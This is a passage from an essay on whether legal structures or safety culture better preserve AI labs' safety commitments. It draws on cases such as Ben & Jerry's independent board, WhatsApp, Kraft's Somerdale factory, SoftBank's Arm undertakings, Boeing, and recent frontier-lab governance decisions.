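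Governments can also repeal or override laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order can't repeal SB 53 by itself, but a federal law could override it. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) noted that Congress had still not passed a comprehensive AI law by September 2026.

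Even so, a law is harder to undo than a company policy. Anthropic rewrote its scaling policy without needing anyone else's permission. To weaken SB 53, legislators would have to vote in public, or federal officials would have to win in Congress or the courts. A company's governance structure is still useful, because a board or a trust can act on dangers that legislators haven't yet addressed. But neither can make up for a law that leaves rivals free to take the same risks.

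California's leaders want to go further. On 18 November 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom proposed minimum safety standards, mandatory outside oversight and a power to shut down AI systems in an emergency (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template*). Two weeks later, Attorney General Rob Bonta and a state senator introduced a bill to put "speed limits" on AI development, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026). Minimum standards would address the main objection to SB 53, that companies largely decide what it requires. But Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his proposal will depend on a new governor and the legislature.

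## What happened to similar promises in other industries?

When the consumer goods company Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, founders Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield secured a merger agreement that gave an independent board power over the company's social mission. The board lasted 25 years, longer than any leading AI lab has existed, before a new owner emptied it in less than two months.

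### The terms of the 2000 sale

According to Fried and Reiter's study of the deal, Unilever filled two of the eleven seats on Ben & Jerry's board, and the independent directors filled the other nine themselves. A court filing published by the Ben & Jerry's Foundation (2026), the company's charitable arm, quotes a clause that barred Unilever from removing an independent director unless a majority of the independent directors asked for it in writing.

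| The independent board | Unilever |
|---|---|
| Had primary responsibility for the social mission | Appointed the chief executive, after consulting one or two directors in good faith |
| Could block uses of the brand that it reasonably judged harmful to the brand's integrity | Ran finance and operations |
| Divided up the company's charitable donations | Kept every power the agreement did not give to the board |

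The last row meant that Unilever had residual control. Unilever also chose the chief executive, to whom every employee answered. The board could decide what Ben & Jerry's stood for, but it couldn't give orders to the people who ran the company's website.

The two sides kept their disputes private for two decades, though the directors sometimes considered suing. The board says that in 2008 the chief executive proposed closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, and that Unilever kept it open after the directors objected. If so, Unilever kept to the agreement even though it had to give up a saving it wanted.

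### The dispute over Israel

An Israeli company had made and sold Ben & Jerry's under licence since the late 1980s, including in the occupied West Bank. In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew the licence when it expired at the end of 2022, saying that sales in the occupied territory were inconsistent with its values. Israeli law forbids companies from refusing customers because of where they live, so leaving the West Bank probably meant leaving Israel too. Against the board's wishes, the chief executive added a promise to stay in Israel to the announcement, and the directors publicly disowned the promise.

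At least six American states told their pension funds to sell Unilever's securities under laws against boycotting Israel. New York's fund alone held $111 million of its shares. The board had tried to let the Israeli licensee's temporary licence lapse, but in June 2022 Unilever settled a lawsuit he had brought by giving him permanent rights to sell the ice cream under its Hebrew and Arabic names.

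The directors sued Unilever, which settled that December. Among other things, it promised two payments of $2.5 million to human rights groups chosen by the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, subject to Unilever's reasonable consent. The two sides then disagreed over her choices, and an arbitrator found Unilever's first rejection of a choice reasonable. In November 2024 the directors sued again. They accused Unilever of withholding money and blocking statements about Gaza, and later about President Trump.

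### How the owner replaced the board

In March 2025 the directors said that Unilever was removing the chief executive, David Stever, because he supported the company's activism. Unilever says Stever resigned voluntarily (Stempel, 2026, *Judge narrows Ben & Jerry’s lawsuit accusing Unilever of silencing social activism*). Greenfield resigned that September after 47 years, saying that the independence Unilever had promised was gone. He had no management role, so the board lost no votes when he left, but the public learned that one of the people who had negotiated the promise thought it was broken.

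In December 2025 Unilever separated its ice cream brands into the Magnum Ice Cream Company, keeping just under 20% of the shares. Magnum changed Ben & Jerry's bylaws to limit independent directors to nine years and applied the limit retroactively, which disqualified Mittal and two others. It also required directors to sign its code of conduct, and the remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign. Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry’s Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026) reported that only two of eight directors remained, both linked to the parent company.

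The merger agreement stopped the owner from dismissing the directors, but Magnum changed the qualifications for the job. Anyone drafting a trust or a special class of shares for an AI lab should check who can change the eligibility rules.

The directors challenged the changes in court, but on 21 August 2026 Judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of their ten claims and part of an eighth. Inklebarger (2026), in *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry’s claims against Unilever*, quotes his reasoning that the agreement listed all the board's powers and that suing on the company's behalf was not among them. The directors can still contest the new eligibility rules and pursue the missed payments in their own names.

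The owner also controlled the money. Ben & Jerry's had been giving its foundation about $5 million a year, but the funding stopped in 2025 during a dispute over an audit. Reuters' *Ben & Jerry's Foundation may suspend operations after funding cut* (2026) reports that the audit found weak financial controls, which the foundation denies. *Ben & Jerry's Foundation says it will shut down amid legal dispute* (Alfred, 2026) reports that Magnum evicted the foundation's three staff in July 2026. The foundation plans to suspend operations on 31 December unless a court rules in its favour, and the case will probably last into next year.

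Days after the August ruling, Ben & Jerry's named three new independent directors and signalled that it would replace the foundation entirely. *Ben & Jerry’s legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn* (Wells-Spackman, 2026) reported that Cohen called the appointments improper, while the company said they followed the merger agreement. *Ben & Jerry’s adds three board members to boost social mission* (Mirza, 2026) reported that the new directors have worked on civil rights, economic equity, free speech and the environment. Magnum has therefore not simply filled the seats with its own managers.

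The old board's conduct is also in dispute. Magnum has accused Mittal of being abusive and fostering a toxic culture, according to Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026). She is suing Unilever and Magnum for defamation, saying they vilified her for supporting Palestinian rights.

Brady (2026), in *The CEO running Ben & Jerry's while its cofounder campaigns*, reports that Ben & Jerry's sales grew 9% in the year to September and that annual revenue exceeds $1 billion. Its chief executive, Jochanan Senf, still promotes causes such as support for refugees in Britain, and has spoken publicly about democracy and the American midterm elections. The company still has a social mission, but the 2000 agreement promised a board that could pursue it when the owner objected, and that promise has not survived so far. The new directors could revive it if they took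 a stand that Magnum dislikes and kept their seats.

### Can guardians do too much?

Fried and Reiter warn that mission guardians' incentives can lead them to do too much. A social mission is open-ended, so a company can't easily reward guardians for achieving it. If investors also can't remove them, little stops them from pursuing their own version of the mission, whatever the consequences. Ben & Jerry's directors harmed Unilever and made permanent the sales they wanted to end. Fried and Reiter call this combination "double trouble", and interpret OpenAI's 2023 crisis in the same way.

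Their preferred remedy is to give investors a kill switch, as Anthropic does. They expect investors to use it mainly against unreasonable guardians, because firing people who were protecting the public from a real danger would provoke criticism and perhaps government intervention. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper.

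Good intentions are not enough. The Ben & Jerry's directors started a fight they lacked the legal power to win, and the Israeli licensee is now in a stronger position. A lab's trustees could make a similar mistake, for instance by forcing out a chief executive who then takes the best researchers to a less careful company.

But Fried and Reiter's conclusion rests on only three companies and depends heavily on how one measures failure. They themselves argue that Israel fell outside the historical mission the board was supposed to protect, which mainly concerned matters such as sustainability, philanthropy and opposition to bovine growth hormone. If so, the directors' defeat over Israel is evidence that they overreached, but it is weak evidence of how well they protected the original mission. Their record on the Waterbury factory and two decades of donations looks much better.

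Fried and Reiter may also overstate the harm to Unilever. Its market value fell by almost $10 billion around the time of the announcement, but the company also published disappointing financial results in the same period. They also count the chief executive's departure as part of the battle, but he left after a failed attempt to buy GlaxoSmithKline's consumer health business, which had angered investors for other reasons.

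A more serious problem is that Fried and Reiter call the Ben & Jerry's directors "fully insulated" from investors, yet Magnum got rid of them within weeks. They acknowledge this in a footnote, but reply that the directors were contesting the move and that everyone had treated them as unaccountable for more than four years. Their paper appeared in May 2026, before the court ruled that the directors could not sue on the company's behalf. The directors were responsible for a mission but did not control the chief executive, the budget or the bylaws, so Ben & Jerry's is at least as good an example of guardians with too little power.

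If Unilever had been able to dismiss the board whenever it liked, it would almost certainly have done so in 2021, and perhaps in 2008, when the directors objected to closing the factory. A power of dismissal protects investors from foolish guardians, but sensible guardians would also know that they could be dismissed the first time they made a costly objection.

Fried and Reiter's account of Anthropic is also out of date. They noted that the founders' shares might make it harder for investors to dismiss the trustees, and assumed that a stock market listing would dilute the founders and weaken this obstacle. Instead, the founders' new special share probably protects the trustees from investors, so the trustees may now worry less about annoying investors and more about annoying the managers they are supposed to supervise.

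### WhatsApp's promises to its users

WhatsApp's founders relied on much less formal protection than Ben & Jerry's had. When Facebook agreed to buy the messaging service for about $19 billion in February 2014, co-founder Jan Koum told users that nothing would change for them, that WhatsApp would stay autonomous, and that ads wouldn't interrupt their conversations. Facebook told the European Commission during the merger review that it couldn't reliably match people's accounts on the two services automatically.

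In August 2016 WhatsApp announced that it would start sharing users' phone numbers and other account data with Facebook. Existing users had 30 days to refuse to let Facebook use the data for advertising. The following May, the European Commission fined Facebook €110 million after finding that Facebook's staff had known in 2014 that matching WhatsApp and Facebook accounts was possible. The fine was for misleading the regulator, not for breaking a promise to users. It was under 1% of the purchase price, and it didn't reverse the merger or stop the sharing.

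The other co-founder, Brian Acton, left in 2017 and gave up about $850 million in shares he would have received by staying. Koum announced his departure in 2018. Acton later told Forbes that their contract entitled them to all their shares early if Facebook tried to make money from WhatsApp without their consent. Facebook's lawyers replied that the company was only exploring the idea, and Acton chose not to challenge them. Even if he had won, the clause would have paid the founders for a broken promise without giving users any way to enforce it. In 2025 WhatsApp began showing ads in a separate tab.

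End-to-end encryption, which prevents WhatsApp from reading messages, fared better. WhatsApp finished introducing it in 2016, two years after the sale, and it outlasted both founders' departures. WhatsApp could change a privacy policy by publishing new text, but removing encryption would have required changing a product that more than a billion people used, while security researchers watched. A lab could also build some safety measures deep into its systems, though outsiders would need enough access to notice if the lab removed them.

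### Cadbury's factory and Arm's jobs

British takeover rules offer something close to a before-and-after comparison, because regulators made bidders' promises enforceable after one company broke its word.

In September 2009, while trying to buy the British chocolate maker Cadbury, the American food company Kraft said it believed it could keep open Cadbury's Somerdale factory near Bristol, which Cadbury planned to close. Kraft gained control in February 2010 and announced a week later that Somerdale would close, with the loss of about 400 jobs. It said Cadbury's move of production to Poland was already too far along.

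The Takeover Panel, which regulates British takeovers, publicly criticised Kraft for making the statement without a reasonable basis, but it couldn't make Kraft keep the factory open. Facing angry members of Parliament, Kraft also promised that for two years it would close no more factories in Britain and make no compulsory redundancies among its manufacturing workers there. It seems to have kept that promise.

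The UK Takeover Panel tightened its rules in 2011 and again in 2015 after Pfizer's failed bid for the drug company AstraZeneca. A bidder can now either state an intention or give a binding undertaking. An undertaking must be specific and last for a stated period, and the bidder must list in advance any circumstances that would release it from the undertaking. The Panel can require an independent supervisor to check progress and ask a court to enforce the undertaking.

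When the Japanese company SoftBank bought the British chip designer Arm for about £24 billion in 2016, it gave undertakings to keep Arm's headquarters in Cambridge and at least double Arm's British workforce within five years. SoftBank reported in 2021 that it had met its undertakings. In March 2022, about six months after they expired, Arm announced that it would cut up to 15% of its staff, mostly in Britain and the United States.

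Enforcement may not explain the whole difference. SoftBank bought Arm to expand it, while Kraft took over a factory whose replacement was already under construction. But SoftBank had to at least double Arm's British workforce, and anybody could count the employees. By contrast, a buyer that promises to "develop AI responsibly" could do almost anything without clearly breaking its word. It could instead promise to give outside testers each new model at least a month before release for five years. A regulator could check that without knowing much about AI.

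The deadline made SoftBank's promise easier to enforce, but it also meant Arm's staff knew when their protection would end. If an AI lab's buyer gave a five-year safety undertaking, it could expire just as the lab's models became dangerous enough to need it. The buyer would therefore have to renew it before it expired, preferably on terms set by someone independent.

### Foundations that own companies

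Many Danish companies, including the drug maker Novo Nordisk and the brewer Carlsberg, are controlled by industrial foundations rather than investors. These foundations are self-governing nonprofits, usually given their controlling stake by the company's founder. A public authority supervises them, and their boards can't simply sell the company and share out the proceeds.

Earlier studies had found foundation-owned companies about as profitable as investor-owned ones, which surprised economists who expected managers to become lazy without shareholders to please. *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership* (Hansmann and Thomsen, 2013) compared 113 foundation-owned Danish companies with one another from 2003 to 2008, and found better results where the foundation's board was more separate from the company's management. This is a concern for OpenAI, whose two boards overlap considerably.

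Thomsen, Poulsen, Børsting and colleagues (2018), in *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners*, found that foundation-owned companies had more stable ownership, replaced their managers less often and borrowed less than other companies. They also tended to survive longer, probably in part because founders donate companies that have already succeeded.

These studies make it hard to argue that companies need investors in control to be well run. They offer much less evidence on whether a foundation would give up large profits for the public's sake. Fried and Reiter point out that most of the Novo Nordisk Foundation's aims, such as paying for medical research, depend on dividends from the company. The foundation can usually serve its mission by helping Novo Nordisk make money, whereas an AI lab's guardians may have to stop the lab from selling its most profitable product.

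### Which promises lasted

| Promise | How specific | Time limit | Who could enforce it | Independent income | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben & Jerry's independent board | Detailed powers, broad mission | None | The directors, but not on the company's behalf | No | Worked for about 20 years; the owner later replaced the directors |
| WhatsApp's privacy | Partly | None | Regulators, if it misled people | No | Data sharing began after two and a half years |
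| Kraft's Somerdale factory | Very | None | Nobody; the Panel could only criticise | No | Broken within a week of the takeover |
| SoftBank's undertakings on Arm | Very | Five years | The Takeover Panel, through the courts | No | Kept; job cuts followed |
| Danish foundations' control | Varies | None | A public authority | Yes, from dividends | Often lasted for generations |

These are well-known cases rather than a random sample, so they can't show how often each kind of promise fails. Kraft's promise was as specific as SoftBank's and failed immediately, which suggests that a precise promise does little good unless somebody can enforce it. Ben & Jerry's had a long, careful contract, but its directors discovered in court that it had not given them the right to sue on the company's behalf. A lab's lawyers should give guardians that right explicitly.

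Money may matter just as much. The Danish foundations own their companies' shares, so a manager who dislikes a foundation's decision can't simply cut off its income. The Ben & Jerry's Foundation was meant to outlast the company but depended on its payments. Anthropic's Trust may have a milder version of this weakness, since Fried and Reiter understand that Anthropic gives it a modest sum for expenses. Owning shares would solve that problem but give the trustees a reason to want the share price to rise. Anthropic could instead give them a fixed sum now, held outside the company and large enough to pay for their own staff and lawyers through a long dispute.

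## Do governance structures or safety culture better explain what lasts?

In 2023 OpenAI's directors had the legal power to remove Altman, but they lost because their employees wouldn't follow them. At Google, hundreds of employees objected to unrestricted military work, but the company didn't have to listen to them and signed the Pentagon deal anyway. People who argue about how to keep a careful lab careful tend to take one of these kinds of failure more seriously than the other.

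### The case for each

Those who put structure first point out that a company's culture depends on who has the power to appoint people. The board picks the chief executive, who decides whom to hire, promote and pay. After a few years, most of the staff are people who were hired or kept on under those decisions. A new owner can change the staff in the same way, but faster. On this view, the staff's good intentions last about as long as the managers who reward them, so founders who want a promise to last should give someone the votes or veto power to protect it. Structure is also easier for outsiders to check than the beliefs of several thousand employees, because it is set out in documents such as the certificate of incorporation.

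Those who put culture first reply that a legal power only permits a few people to act. Those people still have to hear about the problem, understand it and be willing to make enemies over it, and then everybody else has to do as they say. Anthropic's trustees had the right to elect a majority of the board but left a seat empty for at least five months. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can stop a release, but relies on managers to tell it about a danger. Staff who don't care about a rule will usually find a reading of it that lets them carry on as before.

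### An idea from Chernobyl

Safety culture means the shared habits and priorities that determine how staff treat safety when no rule applies and no superior is watching. Advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency introduced the term in their 1986 report on the Chernobyl disaster. The agency's *Safety Culture* (1991) defines it as the characteristics and attitudes that give nuclear safety, "as an overriding priority", the attention it deserves.

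The advisers called safety culture "attitudinal as well as structural". They divided it into a framework, which managers are responsible for, and how staff respond to it. The framework includes adequate funding, rewards and penalties, and, in large organisations, an independent unit that checks safety and reports to senior management. The advisers would probably have found it odd to ask whether structure or culture matters more. Separating the two is still useful for AI labs, because a lab can have an impressive framework and staff who ignore it.

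Chernobyl itself shows why attitudes aren't enough. Aerossurance's *Chernobyl* describes a later finding that several vital operating rules had never been written down, so the operators didn't violate them when they put the reactor in a very dangerous state, although early accounts had blamed them for breaking the rules. Nor had anyone told the plant's operating organisation how hazardous this type of reactor was at low power.

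### Why surveys are an imperfect guide

Researchers usually measure safety climate, which is how much workers think their employer values safety. According to *A Model for Promoting Occupational Safety and Health in Taiwan’s Hospitals*, Zohar, who proposed the concept, looked at factors such as managers' attitudes, the required pace of work and whether working safely affects promotion. Survey teams typically combine the answers from each workplace and compare them with its accident record. *A descriptive analysis of the Fire service Organizational Culture of Safety*, for example, draws on a survey of 10,022 people in 90 fire departments.

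Many studies have found fewer injuries where surveys show a better safety climate, but the surveys have several weaknesses. *Determinants of Safety Climate in Industrial Settings* (da Silva, Bornia and colleagues, 2026) found many competing questionnaires and no consensus on what they should cover. Cause and effect are also hard to separate. *Association between the safety climate and occupational injury* (Min, Jang and colleagues, 2024) looked at Korean workers at a single point in time, and a worker who has been hurt may think worse of the employer because of the injury. Employees may also be too frightened to answer.

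The biggest problem in measuring safety culture at AI labs is that the worst accidents are rare. Researchers can check a safety culture survey against cuts and falls because those injuries are common, but a company can be good at preventing falls and bad at preventing explosions. BP took improving injury rates as a sign that its Texas City refinery was safe, before an explosion there killed 15 people in 2005. If each of six AI labs had a 2% chance of a catastrophe every year, there would still be a better than even chance of none in five years, in which case the labs with the best and worst cultures would have the same record of catastrophes.

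Asking an organisation about its safety culture doesn't help much. The IAEA's advisers predicted that everyone in the industry would respond to their description of it with "But this is what we do already". nuclearsafety.info's *Nuclear Safety Culture* relays better advice from the organisational psychologist Edgar Schein: look for places where a company's behaviour contradicts its stated values. xAI's ratings show how much the method matters. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave xAI 75% for a strong speak-up culture because its framework promised to protect whistleblowers. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute scored xAI's whistleblowing policy at 1 out of 10 and found no evidence of a meaningful safety team.

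### Boeing and the merger

Boeing is the best-known example of a company whose culture supposedly changed after a merger. It bought McDonnell Douglas, a rival aircraft maker, in 1997. Harry Stonecipher, who had run McDonnell Douglas, became Boeing's president and later its chief executive. He told the Chicago Tribune in 2004 that he had meant to change the culture so that Boeing would be run like a business rather than a great engineering firm. Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. In both, flight control software acting on one faulty sensor repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down.

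In 2020, the US House transportation committee blamed the Boeing 737 MAX crashes on production pressure, faulty design assumptions, Boeing's concealment of information and weak oversight by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The committee also uncovered an internal Boeing survey from late 2016, a few months before the FAA approved the plane. Of the employees who responded, all of whom did safety checks on the FAA's behalf, 39% had perceived possible undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. So a survey can give a useful warning if somebody acts on it.

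People disagree about how much of this the merger explains. Many former employees date the decline to the merger in 1997. But Boeing was the buyer, and its chief executive, a Boeing engineer, stayed until 2003. Boeing launched the MAX 14 years after the merger, under a chief executive who came from neither company, because Airbus was selling a more efficient rival. Indonesian investigators also found maintenance and crew mistakes in the first crash. The merger may well have started a shift towards financial targets, but competition and lax regulation could have produced much the same plane without it. If the merger mattered, it did so through the people who got the top jobs, since McDonnell Douglas's side never gained legal control of Boeing.

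Boeing's response to the crashes is more useful evidence. In 2019 its board created a permanent safety committee, set up a confidential reporting portal and had all engineers report up to the chief engineer. Congress ordered an outside review, and the panel read more than 4,000 pages of documents, analysed seven surveys and held over 250 interviews. The FAA's *Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review Report* (February 2024) found a "disconnect" between senior managers and everyone else on safety culture. Interviewees doubted that the reporting systems would protect them from retaliation. Some said Boeing's lawyers had briefed them before the interviews, which probably made them less frank.

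Boeing's staff still didn't trust its structure after the company rebuilt it, which seems to favor culture as the explanation, but the panel traced part of the remaining risk to structure. Boeing had moved the employees who do checks for the FAA away from the managers most likely to pressure them, yet managers could still punish them through pay and layoff rankings. Similarly, a reporting line to the board protects employees less if someone else decides their salary.

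### What is known about culture inside the labs

There is no good public survey of staff at the leading labs. The AI Whistleblower Initiative has designed an anonymous one with Coventry University but doesn't plan to compare companies. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 82% of AI workers in one survey had kept quiet about a safety, capability or accuracy concern in a meeting. When asked why, 42% cited fear of being blacklisted and 40% cited fear of losing shares. A marketing agency ran the survey and it wasn't specific to the leading labs, so the figures deserve little weight.

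The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index compares companies' whistleblowing policies with their records:

| Company | Governance grade | Policy score out of 10 | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B | 5.7 | No recent retaliation case publicly known |
| OpenAI | C | 5.4 | Reviewers found it inconsistent with the policy |
| Google DeepMind | C− | 5.6 | Complaints of retaliation; dissent over military contracts |
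| Meta | D+ | 4.7 | Enforced a non-disparagement agreement |
| xAI | F | 1.0 | Little evidence either way |

The top four policies score within a point of one another, while the grades range from B to D+. The institute's benchmark for a healthy culture includes an anonymous survey in which at least 70% of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. No leading lab appears to have published such a survey.

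Staff testimony is more informative. Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned publicly in September 2026. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that Coxon wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He said Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first". Coxon was arguing for a position, but two current Anthropic team leaders publicly backed parts of it, and one of them, Samuel Marks, added that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

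Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, even though its employees seem to care more about safety than its rivals' employees do and can evidently say so in public. This is some evidence against the view that a lab will be safe if its people care enough.

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources who said that many staff no longer thought the companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Some feared that executives would put profit first. Worried employees are the most likely to talk to a reporter, so these accounts don't show what the typical employee thinks. Anthropic replied that it might hold back "even when it costs us" and said it had delayed training a recent model to improve security. OpenAI said it had adopted new requirements that could slow its releases.

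Anthropic's culture also takes a lot of work to maintain. In February, when the company had about 2,500 employees, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he spends "a third, maybe 40%" of his time on culture, according to Fortune (2026). The company also screens applicants for it. Axios' *Anthropic candidates face blunt money question* (2026) reports that interviewers ask about safety trade-offs that could hurt the company's revenue or share price, and that two former employees didn't remember the question from earlier years. One applicant admitted that he wouldn't be happy if the stock went to zero, and thought the interviewer disliked his answer. Now that the question has been reported, future applicants will presumably prepare the answer they think Anthropic wants.

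### The labs side by side

In the table, "independent money" means funds that nobody who would profit from breaking the commitment can cut off.

| Commitment or attempt to protect it | Formal power outside management | Independent money | Staff support | Founder present | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's ethics board, 2014–21 | Reportedly a contract | No | Leaders in favour | Yes | Lost |
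| OpenAI board's dismissal of Altman, 2023 | Complete | No | About nine in ten against the board | Yes, as the target | Reversed in five days |
| OpenAI's nonprofit control, 2024–25 | Two attorneys general | Yes, from the states | Some former staff in favour | Yes, on the other side | Partly kept |
| OpenAI's safety committee, 2025–26 | Can halt releases | Shares in OpenAI; no known staff | No known opposition | Yes | Two delays of unknown length |
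| Inflection's safety policy, 2024 | None | No | Nearly all left | No | Lapsed in practice |
| xAI's public benefit status, 2024 | None | No | Unknown | Yes | Dropped |
| Google's limits on military AI, 2025–26 | None | No | Hundreds protested | Not running Google | Dropped |
| Anthropic's promise to pause, 2026 | None that could stop the change | No | Unclear | All seven | Dropped |
| Anthropic's limits on military use, 2026 | None that could enforce them | No | No known opposition | All seven | Kept, at a cost |

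A founder's presence explains very little, because founders were present for most of the failures. Formal power explains slightly more, since two of the four cases with it ended at least partly well, compared with one of the five without it. With nine hand-picked cases, that difference could easily be luck, so it makes more sense to compare pairs of cases that are alike in most respects.

OpenAI's board in 2023 and the attorneys general in 2025 faced the same company and the same chief executive, and both were trying to preserve a nonprofit's authority. The board lost, while the officials got much of what they wanted. Employees couldn't pressure the state of Delaware by threatening to resign, and the state's lawyers weren't paid by OpenAI's investors. This is the best evidence for the structural view, but it supports that view only when the power belongs to someone the lab can't hurt. The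 officials also asked for much less than the board had, since they let Altman keep his job and let OpenAI have the ordinary shares its investors wanted.

Anthropic's decisions in February 2026 to drop its promise to pause and to keep its limits on military use are a closer comparison, because the company had the same founders, staff and board for both. Neither structure nor culture can explain the difference, because neither had changed. The consequences differed, though. Refusing the Pentagon meant losing the government's business, whereas pausing would have meant falling behind every competitor for as long as the pause lasted.

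Anthropic and Google can also be compared, because they had to decide within about two months of each other how freely the Pentagon could use their models. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees urged their employers to resist looser limits, but Google signed with the Pentagon anyway. The Long-Term Benefit Trust doesn't explain much of Anthropic's refusal, because its directors didn't become a majority until April. Anthropic's leaders agreed with the limits, while Google's apparently didn't, and Google's staff had no formal way to overrule them. But Google is also far larger, and by April it had seen how the government treated a supplier that refused.

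### Power, willingness and money

Governance structure and safety culture together explain these cases better than either does alone. Structure determines who has the authority to act, but whether they use it depends on the culture, and money limits both.

Safety culture and governance structure also matter over different periods. A board cannot change its staff's loyalties during a five-day crisis, which is why those loyalties so easily outweighed the board's formal authority at OpenAI. Over five years, however, whoever appoints the chief executive can replace most of the people who hold those loyalties. The people at a lab therefore matter most to a researcher choosing an employer for next year, but whether the lab will be careful in 2035 depends more on who appoints the directors.

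Financial pressure affects the whole lab, not only the guardians' budget. A lab that stops while its rivals continue may lose customers, then researchers, then the investors who pay for its computers. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing consensus that the industry may need to slow down, though no lab can afford to do it alone. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reports that in July of that year, lab employees including senior executives asked the American government to help build the tools for a slowdown. Their request suggests they did not think their own companies' cultures were enough.

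A view with three parts can explain almost any outcome afterwards, so I should make a prediction. It would be too strong to predict that a commitment always needs an outside guardian to last, since Anthropic kept its military limits without one because its founders had the power to act and used it. A more defensible prediction is that a commitment will fail when keeping it is expensive if nobody willing to defend it has the power to do so, or if the lab can't survive the cost.

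### Devices that join the two

Some arrangements give formal power to people who already care about safety, or protect them when they speak up. Employee votes are the most direct way to give them power. Anthropic's Class E stock gives staff only a veto over the trustees' choice for one of the Trust's directors. A better version would let a set number of employees refer a disputed release to the trustees by secret ballot.

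SB 53 requires large developers to give staff an anonymous internal channel for whistleblowing and to update those who use it every month on the company's response. AIWI looked at six named AI whistleblowers and found that they had tried internal channels first, and that some change at the company followed in every case. These cases all became public, so they are weak evidence about complaints that went nowhere. Financial pressure can undermine whistleblower protection. Until 2024, OpenAI made departing employees sign non-disparagement agreements to keep shares they had already earned. The Information reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both since improved their whistleblowing policies, though both had lobbied against laws containing such protections.

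In the Future of Life Institute's scoring, OpenAI and Google got full marks for having a separate channel for complaints about senior executives, while Anthropic got zero. This should be easy for Anthropic to fix, because it has independent trustees who could receive such complaints. All nine companies scored zero on monitoring for retaliation in the year after an investigation.

Labs could also have their head of safety report directly to the board or its mission guardian. Boeing's experience suggests that the same body should set that person's pay and approve any dismissal. The institute recommends ending the power of OpenAI's leaders to override the company's internal Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee could go further and hire a few of its own staff to work inside the company.

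### What would count against each view

The structural view would be hard to defend if a guardian with full powers, its own money and good information watched a lab break an important promise and did nothing. It would also be weakened if a lab's staff kept an expensive commitment alive for many years under a new owner who wanted to drop it and was free to do so.

The cultural view would look wrong if a guardian imposed a long, costly delay against the wishes of the chief executive and most of the staff, and the delay held. Culture would also explain very little if anonymous surveys showed that staff at some labs felt much freer to raise concerns, but those labs abandoned their promises just as often as the rest.

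The combined view would be wrong if a lab with anxious investors and a close rival delayed releasing its best model for six months, even though nobody with the power to require the delay wanted it.
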